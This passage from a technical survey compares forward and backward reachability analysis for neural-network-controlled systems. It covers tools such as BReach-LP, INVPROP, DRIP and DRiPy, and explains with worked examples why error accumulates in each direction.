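The horizon seems to be five steps, since Rober and colleagues illustrate the remaining error on this benchmark with points from the fifth backward set. If so, the area of BReach-LP's box relative to the tightest one grew by an average factor of about 1.9 per step, compared with 1.4 for HyBReach-LP and 1.3 for ReBReach-LP. These are averages over a single run of a small system, and the growth may not continue at the same rate. But all three factors are above 1, so backward analysis didn't escape error growth on this benchmark.

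### Joining the steps

ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP both use joint-step bounding. In BReach-LP, a state belongs to the third backward set if it can reach the second box. In the joint versions, it must also be able to continue into the first box and then into the unsafe set, using a control within the network bounds at every step. In the spring example, this removes all the surplus. The state $(1.1875, 0.375)$ is excluded because its path misses the unsafe set, and the third box shrinks to the true square.

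ReBReach-LP first runs BReach-LP from start to finish. It then repeats the steps with the joint constraints, bounding the network over the boxes from the first run instead of the larger backreachable boxes. HyBReach-LP applies the joint constraints in a single pass and still uses the backreachable boxes. Comparing the tools' errors gives a rough idea of what each change contributes. The joint constraints reduce the error from 24.5 to 4.68, and the second pass over smaller regions reduces it further to 2.97.

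ReBReach-LP did much worse in a longer test by another team. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) ran it on a double integrator for ten steps, with an unsafe set half a unit wide in both position and velocity. They found that its bounds became looser with every step back, and its last set had 4,021 times the area of the true one.

That figure isn't comparable with the 3.97 in the table, because Kotha and colleagues divide by the area of the true set, not by the area of the tightest box around it. If the true set is very thin after ten steps, even the tightest box could be many times too large. So we can't tell how much of the 4,021 accumulated from step to step and how much comes from the final box. Both kinds of excess area cause false alarms for a user who has to decide whether a state is dangerous.

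In the same test, the paper's own method, INVPROP, ended with a set 1.46 times the true area, or about 4% average growth per step over ten steps. It took 17.9 s, compared with 42.9 s for ReBReach-LP. INVPROP encloses the set with 40 straight lines at evenly spaced angles instead of a box. It also treats the ten steps as one 21-layer network and bounds every neuron using the requirement that the final state be in the unsafe set.

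Kotha and colleagues explain the benefit of that requirement with a tiny network whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. The input $x$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, and we want the inputs for which the output lies between 1 and 1.02. The first neuron receives $x$ itself. If we use only the input range, we know only that this neuron receives a value between $-2$ and $2$. If we work back from the output alone, we learn only that it receives at most 1.02. Using both constraints together narrows the range much further. A negative $x$ would give an output below 1, so $x$ is at least 0. The output is then $2x + 1$, so $x$ is at most 0.01.

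A bound on one neuron can tighten the bounds on all the others, so INVPROP passes through the layers repeatedly. At the tenth step, these repeated passes reduced the area of the computed set by about four orders of magnitude. Considering all ten steps together would therefore not have been enough on its own.

The result shows that backward sets don't have to inflate badly, at least on a system with two state variables and a small network. It is less clear whether this holds for larger systems and networks. Kotha and colleagues note that the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, and in this method each added time step makes the network deeper.

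### Paths that exist only in the computed sets

Joint constraints leave some error even when the tool bounds the network over very small cells. Rober and colleagues cut the backreachable set of the double integrator into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and took the resulting error, which was still above zero, as the best their method could do. HyBReach-LP reached the same error in 2 s by placing its cells where the bound was loosest, while a uniform grid of 12 by 12 hadn't reached it after 5 s.

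Rober and colleagues explain the remainder with two points in the fifth box. The constraints allow each point to travel through the fourth, third, second and first boxes and end in the unsafe set, but the paths don't stay inside the true backprojection sets, which are smaller than the boxes. They conclude that the method needs shapes that fit the sets better than boxes do.

The boxes can't create a false path by themselves, however, because such a path has to include at least one control that the network wouldn't output. If the program had to use the network's exact control at every step, any path that ended in the unsafe set would be a real trajectory, and its starting point would belong to the true backprojection set by definition.

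Even with 10,000 cells, the bounds can still allow such a control because the cells tighten them only for the step that the tool is currently computing. To compute the second backward set, as Rober and colleagues describe in their paper on partitioning, the tool also needs network bounds for the first step. It can't reuse the bounds from the separate cells, because each holds only in its own cell, so it bounds the network again over the whole first box. These looser bounds then apply in every later calculation. A path can enter a corner of the first box where the network would steer away from the unsafe set, but the loose bounds still allow a control that takes the path into it.

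So even in the joint method, each source of excess increases the other, and a finer grid at the current step doesn't stop this. Splitting the unsafe set into pieces does help, because a smaller set of states leads into each piece and the boxes stay smaller at every backward step. With this change, Rober and colleagues reduced the error below the limit for grids.

Joint-step bounding can leave much more excess than this on larger systems. Akinwande and colleagues computed a backward set for a six-variable benchmark that models the rotation of an aircraft, considering all five steps together. The set's volume was 25,700, but it fell to 125 when they repeatedly narrowed the region over which they bounded the system. Both sets are guaranteed to contain the true one, so at least 99.5% of the larger set was excess.

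### A joint step after every third single step

For nonlinear physics, computing many steps jointly is slow because the program contains integer variables for every copy of the network. As a compromise, Rober and colleagues computed three backward sets for the nonlinear ground robot one step at a time, then one set jointly, and repeated the pattern. The target was an arbitrary region, not the obstacle from the safety proof. They compared the computed boxes with the true sets, which they approximated by simulating 50,000 random states.

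The jointly computed boxes were tighter than the ones computed step by step, but both became looser as the analysis went further back. Loose network bounds can't be the cause here, because BReach-MILP encodes the network exactly. Rober and colleagues attribute the looseness to the excess that builds up in the individual steps and to the shape of the true sets, which become less like boxes over time. Even the tightest box would fit such a set loosely, so some of the gap visible in their plot isn't accumulated error. The plot doesn't separate the two effects.

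The spring example shows why an occasional joint step would slow the growth without necessarily stopping it. After six steps the true set is again the square with an area of 1. Boxing after every step gives an area of about 42. If we join the steps in pairs and draw a box only after each pair, the area is 6.5, which is what three single steps produced before. The excess still compounds, but only once per pair. (Joining them in threes happens to give no excess in this example, because the true set is exactly a square at those moments.)

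### Whether the excess reaches the initial set

Someone who favours backward analysis can accept all these measurements and still argue that they matter little, because a safety proof requires only that the backward boxes miss the initial set. A box with 25 times the necessary area is good enough if the excess lies outside the initial set. The ground-robot proofs worked this way, since the boxes only had to stay clear of a square 3.5 units from the obstacle. When the first box lies entirely inside the obstacle, the size of the later ones makes no difference.

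This is correct but limited, and it means we can't tell from an error of 24.5 whether BReach-LP would fail on a given safety problem. The double-integrator experiment measured areas and didn't test a proof against an initial set.

The reply depends on the gap between the initial set and the computed backward sets, though, and inflation shrinks that gap as the horizon grows. In the spring example, take an initial set with positions from 0.9 to 1.1 and velocities from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. Every trajectory from this set is safe for all time, because it returns to its starting state every six steps without entering the unsafe square. The first two step-by-step boxes miss the initial set, the second by only 0.025 in position, but the third contains it completely. A tool that used these boxes would prove safety for two steps and raise a false alarm at the third.

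Excess that is harmless at one step can cause harm later, because it carries over into the next target. Even if the surplus in the second box is on the far side of the obstacle, the surplus in the fifth may still be harmful. An assumed operating domain limits the growth, and Rober and colleagues recommend one partly because states with very high velocities can stretch the backward sets over a huge range of positions. But the domain also contains the initial set, so boxes that grew to fill it would overlap the initial set.

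The same argument applies to forward analysis, whose excess does no harm until it touches the unsafe set. In either direction, the excess matters only if it crosses the gap between the two sets within the horizon. The argument therefore favors backward analysis only if the backward excess grows more slowly or in a less harmful direction.

It also conflicts with a benefit of backward analysis, which is being able to compute the sets once and check any starting state against them later. A vehicle that compares its current state with stored backward sets while moving has no single initial set, so it may be anywhere, including in the excess. At an error of 24.5, at least 96% of the last box consists of states that don't lead into the unsafe set in that number of steps. The vehicle would have to treat all of them as dangerous unless it had a tighter bound.

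## Why contraction and expansion may decide which direction is worse

Excess grows in both directions, so the comparison depends on how fast it grows and where it ends up. Mitchell argued in 2007 that the system's motion largely determines which direction is worse. If nearby trajectories draw together as time runs forward, forward errors shrink with them, but backward errors grow because the same trajectories spread apart when followed backward. Mitchell concluded that backward analysis is more likely to run into numerical problems, especially in strongly contracting systems, where forward analysis works best.

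### Running time in reverse

Forward and backward algorithms are interchangeable whenever the system can be run backward in time, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the difference. For a continuous-time system $\dot x = f(x)$, the reversed system is $\dot x = -f(x)$. A forward tool that starts from the unsafe set and follows the reversed system computes the backward reachable set of the original system. Mitchell proves this for systems with inputs too, provided the reversed system has exactly one trajectory through each state for each input.

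If a neural controller acts continuously, we can reverse the motion without inverting the network. We evaluate the network at the current state as usual and flip the sign of the resulting velocity. But real controllers can't act continuously. They update the command at intervals and hold it in between, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) points out. Reversing the motion is then difficult for the same reason as in discrete-time loops, because the command depends on the earlier state, which is still unknown.

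Mitchell's warning applies to computing backward sets, whichever algorithm is used. A forward algorithm that computes a backward set by running on the time-reversed system has the same problem as a backward algorithm. A backward algorithm that computes a forward set avoids the problem because it reverses time twice.

### How an error grows along a trajectory

Suppose a tool misplaces a state by a small amount $\delta x$. After a time $t$, the resulting error is about $\Sigma(t)\,\delta x$, where the sensitivity matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

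$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = F\,\Sigma, \qquad \Sigma(0) = I$$

and $F$ contains the partial derivatives of $f$ along the trajectory. If $F$ is constant and has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, the matching part of the error is multiplied by $e^{\lambda t}$. Reversing time replaces $F$ with $-F$ and the factor with $e^{-\lambda t}$. A large negative eigenvalue therefore makes errors vanish quickly in one direction and explode in the other.

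Mitchell's example is a toggle circuit, whose output has twice the period of its input. Engineers had used forward analysis to prove that a chain of these circuits works as a counter. In a simulation of the circuit, $F$ had eigenvalues with real parts of about $-1000$ or below, even after Mitchell rescaled time to suit the circuit's speed. Forward errors become negligible, but a backward error could grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, within the simulated interval.

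The analysis also covers hybrid systems, which move continuously but sometimes jump. If a jump sends $x$ to $r(x)$ and $R$ is the matrix of derivatives of $r$, the jump multiplies forward errors by $R$ and backward errors by $R^{-1}$, at least when all nearby trajectories jump at the same moment. A jump that pulls states together therefore enlarges backward errors. Trajectories almost parallel to the surface that triggers the jump add further errors, because a small displacement greatly changes when they jump. ReLU networks also switch between affine pieces, but they are continuous. In a continuous-time loop, neither the state nor the velocity jumps at the switch, so Mitchell's formula adds no error there.

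The paper's example of $\delta x$ is floating-point rounding. Mitchell's April 2007 slides also include the error from replacing the true set with a larger one of a convenient shape, which matters more for neural loops. Boxing causes this kind of error, but the excess from a box may be too large for a formula that ignores second-order terms.

Extending the argument to discrete-time network loops is an inference, because Mitchell derives the sensitivity results for continuous and hybrid systems and warns that they may not apply to discrete ones, whose approximation errors are of a different kind. By "discrete", Mitchell seems to mean systems with finitely many states, such as digital hardware. A neural loop has continuous states but moves in steps, so the closest match in Mitchell's framework is a hybrid system that only jumps, with $r = f$. On each affine piece of the network, with slope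 $K$, the matrix $R$ is $A + BK$. The analogy requires every step to be reversible, which isn't always true.

### One variable with a fixed error

The smallest model with this behaviour has one state variable and the step $x(t+1) = a\,x(t)$, where $0 < |a| < 1$. Suppose that after every step the tool moves each end of its interval outward by a fixed amount $\delta$. Forward, each step multiplies the existing excess by $|a|$ and adds $\delta$, so after $t$ steps the excess at each end is

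$$\delta\,\frac{1-|a|^t}{1-|a|} \;<\; \frac{\delta}{1-|a|}$$

Going back $\tau$ steps, the tool divides by $|a|$ each time, and the excess at each end is

$$\delta\,|a|\,\frac{|a|^{-\tau}-1}{1-|a|}$$

which grows like $|a|^{-\tau}$. This is Mitchell's asymmetry. The ranking reverses, however, if we divide the excess by the size of the true set. The true forward set shrinks towards a point while the excess stays near its limit, so the relative excess grows without bound. The true backward set expands at the same rate as its excess, so the relative excess stays bounded.

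The table uses $a = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and starting intervals two units wide. Each relative figure is the excess at one end divided by half the true width.

| Steps | Forward excess | Backward excess | Forward excess, relative | Backward excess, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 102 | 205 | 0.10 |

Excess makes a safety proof fail only if it crosses the gap between the two sets, so the absolute size of the excess matters. But the gap also changes with time. Suppose the initial set runs from 1 to 3 and the unsafe set from 4 to 6. After ten steps forward, the true set lies between 0.001 and 0.003, almost 4 units from the unsafe set, and the excess of 0.2 covers 5% of that gap. After ten steps backward, the true set runs from 4,096 to 6,144. The excess is 102, but the gap to the initial set is 4,093, so the excess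 covers only 2.5% of it.

The backward test has the larger margin here, even though its excess is 500 times as large. Each backward step stretches the gap and the existing excess by the same factor, so the exponential growth cancels. For simplicity, this assumes that there is only one direction in which to stretch and that the error per step is fixed, although network bounds tend to loosen over larger regions.

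*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) shows that backward stretching needn't make a computation with many variables too inaccurate to use either, at least without a network. Its formula for the backward set at time $t$ includes the factor $e^{-At}$, which stretches the set wherever the forward system contracts. The method applies this factor once for each time of interest instead of enclosing the set in a box after every step. Shortening the time step can make the excess in any direction chosen for the calculation arbitrarily small, and the method handles systems with well over a hundred state variables.

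### Two variables and repeated boxing

With two variables and a box after every step, the cancellation can fail. Take the double integrator with the illustrative controller $u = -0.4p - v$, where $p$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. One forward step multiplies the state by $M$, and one backward step multiplies it by $M^{-1}$:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2.5 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

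The determinant of $M$ is 0.2, so every forward step shrinks the area of the true set to a fifth and every backward step multiplies it by five.

Let the initial set have positions from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and velocities from $-0.2$ to $0.2$. Moving this box forward one step and enclosing the result in a box gives the same box, so the box stays the same at every step even though the true set inside it shrinks. An unsafe set with positions from $0.75$ to $1.25$ and velocities from $-0.25$ to $0.25$ lies outside the box, so forward analysis proves safety for every horizon.

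Step-by-step backward analysis of the same loop goes wrong after a few steps, even with the controller known exactly and no control limits:

| Steps back | Positions in the box | Velocities in the box | Overlaps the initial set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.6$ to $0.6$ | $0.5$ to $3.5$ | No |
| 2 | $-8.8$ to $-1.3$ | $0.8$ to $15.3$ | No |
| 3 | $-38$ to $-1.9$ | $-15$ to $59$ | No |
| 4 | $-146$ to $36$ | $-134$ to $230$ | Yes |

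The overlap at step 4 is a false alarm. The true backward sets move away from the origin by a factor of about 2.2 per step on average, but the sides of the boxes grow almost fivefold, so the boxes eventually reach the initial set. A single box drawn around the exact four-step set would have positions from $-84$ to $-26$ and would miss the initial set by a wide margin. The false alarm therefore comes from the combination of expansion and repeated boxing.

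A relative measure of error would rank the forward analysis as worse, even though its box proves safety and the backward box doesn't. By the formula Rober and colleagues use, the error after four steps is about 33 for the forward box and 25 for the backward box. In the long run, the ratio of box area to true area grows fivefold per step in both directions. The two rates are always equal for an invertible linear loop with two variables, because inverting a two-by-two matrix only rearranges its entries, changes some signs and divides by the determinant.

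Control limits slow the backward growth. Once the command reaches its limit, small changes in the state no longer change it, so a step stretches the set only by $A$. For the double integrator, $A$ preserves area because its determinant is 1. Limiting commands to between $-1$ and $1$ delays the backward boxes' first overlap with the initial set from the fourth step to the ninth. The limits don't affect the forward proof, because no state in the initial box produces a command larger than 0.4 in size.

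### When a step can't be reversed

As the determinant approaches zero, a backward step stretches areas without limit. At zero, the step has no inverse. For the double integrator this happens with $u = -p - 1.5v$, which brings every state to the origin in exactly two steps if the control has no limits. Suppose the unsafe set has positions from 0.5 to 1.5 and velocities from $-2.5$ to $-1.5$. The states that enter it in one step are those with

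$$3 \le 2p + v \le 5$$

The first backprojection set is an infinitely long diagonal strip. No state enters the unsafe set in exactly two steps, because by then the system is at the origin, so the second backprojection set is empty.

A box around a diagonal strip has to cover the whole plane, so a backward tool that uses boxes would flag every initial set as possibly unsafe, including the safe square where $p$ and $v$ both lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Forward analysis of that square gives a box with $|p| \le 0.375$ and $|v| \le 0.75$ after one step. The box then stays the same and never reaches the unsafe set.

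Control limits remove this problem for the double integrator. If the command must lie between $-1$ and $1$, only states with positions from 1.5 to 4.5 and velocities from $-3.5$ to $-0.5$ can enter the unsafe set in one step, whatever the controller does. The same reasoning works whenever $A$ is invertible and both the control and the unsafe set are bounded. A region where a ReLU network gives every state the same command therefore doesn't by itself make the loop's backprojection set unbounded.

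Control limits don't help if $A$ is singular in a way that erases information. Suppose one state variable stores an old sensor reading that the next step overwrites and the controller doesn't use. Any value of that variable leads to the same next state, so a non-empty backprojection set extends infinitely far along it. Akinwande and colleagues define predecessor sets over the whole state space, so their definition allows unbounded sets. A tool can restrict these sets to the operating domain, but they still span the domain in that direction.

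### A forward bound for neural loops

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a forward result for neural loops that resembles the limit $\delta/(1-|a|)$. They analyse a continuously acting network and follow the lower and upper corners of a box with a differential equation. Without disturbances, the distance from either corner to a true trajectory, measured by its largest coordinate, is at most

$$e^{ct}\,d_0 + \ell\,\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}$$

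Here $d_0$ is the initial distance, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the network bounds, $\ell$ measures how strongly the control affects the motion, and $c$ is a rate of contraction or expansion. If $c$ is negative, the first term vanishes over time and the second stays below $\ell\varepsilon/|c|$. If $c$ is positive, the bound grows exponentially.

The rate $c$ describes the boxes, which may not shrink even when the true trajectories move closer together, as in the two-variable example above. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to examine the boxes as well as the controller.

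Since $c$ is usually hard to compute for a network, Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler upper estimate, which adds a term for the network's steepest slope to the rate of the system without the network. The added term is never negative, so the estimate can confirm contraction only if the boxes already contract without feedback. It doesn't account for a controller's stabilising effect on an otherwise unstable system. Their algorithm instead measures how fast each box widens during the analysis and splits the ones that widen too much.

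Designers can also train a controller for contraction. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes how to learn a controller together with a distance measure, and how to prove that trajectories get closer under that measure throughout a chosen region. The proof alone doesn't guarantee that trajectories stay in the region. It also doesn't imply that boxes shrink, because the learned distance can differ from the widths of a box.

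### Obstacles and goals

Mitchell's conclusion that backward analysis is more fragile than forward analysis rests partly on a judgement about which models engineers build. Strong forward expansion makes a system unpredictable, and Mitchell argues that people rarely write deterministic models of such systems. The slides do include one that is sensitive to its starting state, a rocking block that may or may not tip over. A robot that has to choose a side of an obstacle is similarly sensitive, because the designer wants nearly identical starting points to lead to different routes.

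The rule that the ground robot's network imitates shows this at the point $(-2, 0)$, one unit in front of the obstacle. A small horizontal distance between two robots halves in one step. Vertically, the rule moves a robot just above the axis up by 0.39 and one just below it down by 0.39, so the two end up at least 0.78 apart however close they started.

A continuous network has to replace that jump with a steep slope. If the slope is even across a band 0.1 wide, one step multiplies vertical distances inside the band by about 9. The step also halves distances along the axis, so it multiplies areas by about 4.6. A backward step through the band reverses both effects and shrinks areas to less than a quarter of their size. On this part of the state space, backward analysis has the advantage that Mitchell attributes to forward analysis.

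Outside the band, forward analysis has the advantage again. Just above or below it, a forward step multiplies vertical distances by 1.25 and still halves horizontal ones, so areas shrink to about 63% going forward and grow by 60% going backward. Backward analysis therefore has the advantage only in the narrow band where the controller makes its choice, and even there the backward set gets longer along the direction of approach. Because trajectories near the band contract in one direction and expand in another, neither analysis avoids error growth completely.

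A controller that settles to a goal instead draws trajectories together from all sides, which helps forward analysis but stretches backward sets. This is consistent with the contrast Rober and colleagues found between the ground robot and the double integrator. Those experiments don't isolate the effect of contraction, though, because the two systems also differ in their physics, networks and unsafe sets.

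Many vehicles have trajectories that converge at some times and spread at others. A controller might first draw a car towards the centre of its lane and later steer it around an obstacle. Backward analysis starts at the obstacle, so it first covers the part of the drive where trajectories spread. If it finds no states there that lead into the obstacle, it can stop. Otherwise, its next steps go back to where the controller was pulling the car towards the centre, and the sets widen across the lane.

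## How much backward error comes from the region over which the network is bounded

At each step, a forward tool has a set that contains the current state. The network acts on that state, so the tool can bound the network over that set, which serves as the relaxation region. A backward tool starts each step with a set that contains the next state. The network acts on the earlier state, which is still unknown, so the tool must first choose a relaxation region guaranteed to contain it. If that region is much too large, the result is looser at this step and at every step after it.

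This error comes from the algorithm, whereas the stretching in contracting systems comes from the system itself. A better algorithm might therefore remove it.

### The first guess

A backward tool can take its first region from the control limits, by computing the backreachable box, or use the whole operating domain. The size of the backreachable box depends heavily on the limits. If a double integrator's control lies between $-L$ and $L$, and the target is one unit wide in position and velocity, the box is $2+L$ wide in position and $1+2L$ wide in velocity. With $L=1$ its area is 9. A user who doesn't know the network's range and enters $L=10$ to be safe gets an area of 252 for the same network and target.

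The problem gets worse with more state variables. The network for the linearised quadrotor imitates a rule that, as Rober and colleagues describe it, issues commands of up to 4 in each direction near the obstacle. The unsafe set is two units wide in all six variables. If the control limits are also 4, the backreachable box is 8 units wide in each position and 10 in each velocity, so its volume is 8,000 times that of the unsafe set. A forward tool would first bound the network over the initial set, which is only 0.5 units wide in each position and at most 0.04 in each velocity.

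An operating domain can shrink the first region, but the proof then depends on the domain being correct. For linear physics, Rober and colleagues assume that the domain contains every possible earlier state. They don't force the simulated state to stay inside it, because clipping the state would make the physics nonlinear. If a state outside the domain could reach the target, the computed set might omit that state.

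It is easy to specify a domain that mistakenly excludes the initial states. In the unicycle benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the printed domain limits the car's speed to between $-1$ and $1$, but the car starts at about 1.5. This may be a misprint. A tool that used the printed domain would never find an overlap between a backward set and the initial set, whatever the network did.

Kotha and colleagues describe the bounds inside the network as almost vacuous when the domain is the only constraint on the input. Verification tools usually check a network on a small region around a known input, and their methods rely on that region being small.

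### DRIP: bound, shrink and repeat

DRIP, the tool by Everett and colleagues, repeatedly refines the region over which it bounds the closed loop. It starts with the backreachable box, bounds the closed loop over it and keeps only the states that could enter the target under those bounds. It then bounds the closed loop again over this smaller region, which gives tighter bounds and usually an even smaller region, and repeats this for a chosen number of rounds.

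The shrinking never discards a state that leads into the target. The first region contains all such states, and the bounds are valid at each of them, so they all pass the test and stay in the second region. The same argument applies to every later round, so the user can stop after any round and still have a valid over-approximation.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, which can have slanted sides. Suppose the target contains the states that satisfy $Gx \le h$, with one row of $G$ for each face. The tool asks CROWN for a lower bound on $G f(x)$, where $f$ is one step of the closed loop:

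$$Mx + n \ \le\ G f(x) \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

A state that leads into the target must satisfy $G f(x) \le h$, and therefore also

$$Mx \ \le\ h - n$$

Each face of the target thus gives one face of the earlier set. The target and the closed loop determine the directions of these faces, so the user doesn't have to choose them. The tool also skips most of the linear programs that BReach-LP solves to find the sides of its boxes.

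A slanted set is of limited use as a relaxation region if the tool has to enclose it in a box before bounding the network. DRIP avoids this by writing each state in the polytope as a weighted average of its corners. It adds a layer in front of the network that turns the weights into a state, and bounds the enlarged network over all possible weights. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and CROWN's bounds are easy to evaluate over the set of such weights.

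Everett and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on the double integrator, with the same network as in the earlier experiments and five backward steps. Refinement alone, with boxes and linear programs, tightened the sets substantially, but rounds beyond the fifth brought no improvement. Polytopes with five rounds of refinement gave nearly perfect bounds on the first three sets, but the last two remained somewhat loose. This version still enclosed each polytope in a box when it bounded the network. When DRIP bounded the network over the polytope itself, the last two sets became much tighter.

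The full method reduced the final error by a factor of 371 compared with BReach-LP, in a similar running time of about 0.3 s and without any partitioning. The experiment doesn't isolate how much of this reduction comes from the relaxation region, because the shape of the set also determines the region. A box around a slanted set includes corners that refinement can't remove, and the tool then has to bound the network over those corners.

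The factor would probably be smaller against a stronger baseline. BReach-LP computes one step at a time, and joint-step bounding with a second pass had already reduced its error about eightfold on this benchmark. DRIP also works one step at a time, but it doesn't enclose each set in a box before using it as the next target, so it avoids most of the wrapping effect.

Akinwande and colleagues write that DRIP removes the need for control limits. This slightly overstates it, because DRIP's first region is still the backreachable box, which depends on those limits. But the limits affect the final answer much less if the rounds of refinement can shrink the region.

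### The number of faces

Polytopes can also become complex quickly, because every round adds as many faces as the target has. With two state variables and five rounds per step, the first target has 4 faces and the first backward set has up to 24. This set is the next target, so each round of the second step can add 24 faces, for a total of up to 124. After five steps, the worst case is 15,624 faces. The number of faces can grow in proportion to $k^T$, where $k$ is the number of rounds per step and $T$ is the number of steps.

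Bounding the network over the polytope also requires listing its corners, which can outnumber its faces. With six state variables, the number of corners can grow with the cube of the number of faces. For larger systems, Everett and colleagues suggest the version that boxes the relaxation region, since it doesn't need the corners. Another option is to enclose each set in a simpler shape before the next step. This keeps the number of faces constant but brings back some of the wrapping effect. Everett and colleagues found this step unnecessary in their experiments, which used systems with only two state variables.

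INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, fixes the number of faces in advance. On the double integrator, ten steps back, repeatedly tightening the neuron bounds made the intervals for the second hidden layer about 100 times narrower in total. Large gains are also possible with more than two variables. On the six-variable quadrotor, INVPROP's final bounds were 257 times tighter than those from the method of Rober and colleagues, and it computed them 3.29 times faster.

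### When refinement converges

A model with one state variable shows how much excess the refinement loop leaves. The true step is $x(t+1) = a\,x(t)$. When the tool bounds this step over a region of width $r$, its upper and lower bounds on the next state differ by $\kappa r$. The gap for a single ReLU is also proportional to the region's width if the kink stays in the middle of the region.

A forward tool bounds the step over the current set. If this set has width $w$, the true next set has width $|a|w$ and the computed one has width $|a|w + \kappa w$. Each step therefore inflates the set by a factor of

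$$1 + \frac{\kappa}{|a|}$$

A backward tool starts from a target of width $w$ and a first region of width $r_0$. The states that could enter the target under the bounds form an interval of width $r_1$, which is the region for the next round:

$$r_{k+1} = \frac{w + \kappa r_k}{|a|}$$

If $\kappa < |a|$, the widths converge to $w/(|a|-\kappa)$, whatever the first region was. The true width is $w/|a|$, so each backward step inflates the set by a factor of

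$$\frac{1}{1 - \kappa/|a|}$$

For example, let $|a| = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, and take a target one unit wide. The true earlier set is 1.25 wide. If the first region is an operating domain 100 units wide, the first round returns a width of 13.75, the second 2.97, the third 1.62 and the fourth 1.45, and the widths converge to 1.43.

Over ten steps with these values, the backward set becomes about 3.8 times as wide as the true one, and the forward set about 3.2 times. The backward factor is always larger because a forward tool bounds the network over the set it already has, while a backward tool has to bound it over the set it is about to return, including the excess from the current step. The difference is less than 2% per step in this example, so refinement removes almost all of the disadvantage.

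Without refinement, the control limits matter much more. Suppose the physics is $x + u$ and the network outputs $u = -0.2x$, which again gives $a = 0.8$. A tool that bounds the network just once per step, over the backreachable interval, and keeps only states inside that interval gets the following widths after five steps from a target one unit wide:

| Calculation | Width after five steps | Relative to the true width |
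|---|---|---|
| True backward set | 3.05 | 1 |
| Refined to the limit at each step | 5.95 | 1.95 |
| One pass per step, control between $-1$ and $1$ | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| One pass per step, control between $-10$ and $10$ | 31 | 10.2 |

The true loop is the same in every row. With tight limits, refinement helps only modestly because the first guess at the region is already good. With limits ten times as wide, most of the error comes from that guess.

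If $\kappa$ is at least as large as $|a|$, refinement fails because every round returns an interval wider than the one it started from, and the tool has to keep its first region. This is most likely with a strongly contracting controller, where $|a|$ is small. At $|a| = \kappa = 0.1$, the forward set doubles in width relative to the true set at each step, but its actual width still falls to a fifth of its previous value. The backward tool can't improve on the region set by its control limits or operating domain.

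### Cutting the region into cells

Partitioning can make refinement work in such cases. If the tool cuts the region into $m$ equal cells, each cell is $r/m$ wide, so the gap shrinks to $\kappa r/m$ and the condition becomes $\kappa/m < |a|$. In the example above, two cells are enough for the widths to converge.

Dividing the region into equal cells takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, so the guided partitioning of Rober and colleagues concentrates its cells where tighter network bounds can change the result. It first draws random states from the backreachable box, simulates them and puts a box around those that reach the target. Any valid bound must contain nearly all of this inner box, so tightening the network bounds there can't shrink the result. The method then picks the cell that extends furthest from the inner box. If that cell contains samples that reached the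 target, the method splits it so that they all fall on one side. Otherwise, it cuts the cell in half. It stops splitting a cell when the cell becomes very small or when no state in it can satisfy the constraints.

Simulation guides only the choice of cells. If the samples miss part of the true set, the tool may cut in the wrong places and return a looser bound, but the proof remains valid.

### Refinement with nonlinear physics

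When the physics is nonlinear, a tool has to bound the equations of motion as well as the network, and a large region can loosen both bounds. Akinwande and colleagues extended DRIP to such systems as DRiPy. In each round, DRiPy builds piecewise-linear bounds on the physics over the current region and combines them with an integer-program encoding of the network. It then solves for the smallest and largest possible values of each state variable. These values define a smaller box, over which the tool rebuilds the bounds and the encoding. It stops when a round reduces the volume by about 1% or less, or after ten rounds. The first region is the operating domain, so the user doesn't have to supply control limits.

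Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the earlier method for nonlinear physics, which does need control limits. The benchmarks were TORA (an actuated cart), a unicycle model of a car, and the attitude of an aircraft. For each system's smallest controller, the table gives the volume of the set computed after five steps, with the tools treating the steps jointly.

| Benchmark | State variables | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
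|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1,840 | 151 | 40 |
| Attitude | 6 | 373,000 | 25,700 | 125 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of refinement, which reduced the volume by a factor of about 4 for TORA and the unicycle and about 200 for the aircraft. Volumes exaggerate the difference when there are many variables. On average, each side of the box shrank by a factor of 1.4 for TORA and the unicycle and 2.4 for the aircraft.

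The comparison with HyBReach-MILP is harder to interpret because the experiment limited every solver call to 900 s. A call that reaches the limit still returns a valid but loose bound. HyBReach-MILP often reached it on the unicycle and the aircraft, so its large volumes there are partly due to the time limit. On TORA, where every tool finished in under ten seconds, its set was slightly smaller than DRiPy's unrefined one. The time limit can't explain the gain from refinement, since each unrefined DRiPy run took less than 150 s in total.

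In the aircraft benchmark, the operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. The set from HyBReach-MILP covers 63% of it, although the unsafe set has a volume below 0.001 and the five steps span only half a second. The unrefined DRiPy set covers about 4% of the domain, and the refined one covers 0.02%. Akinwande and colleagues don't give the volume of the true set, so we can't tell how much of the refined set is excess.

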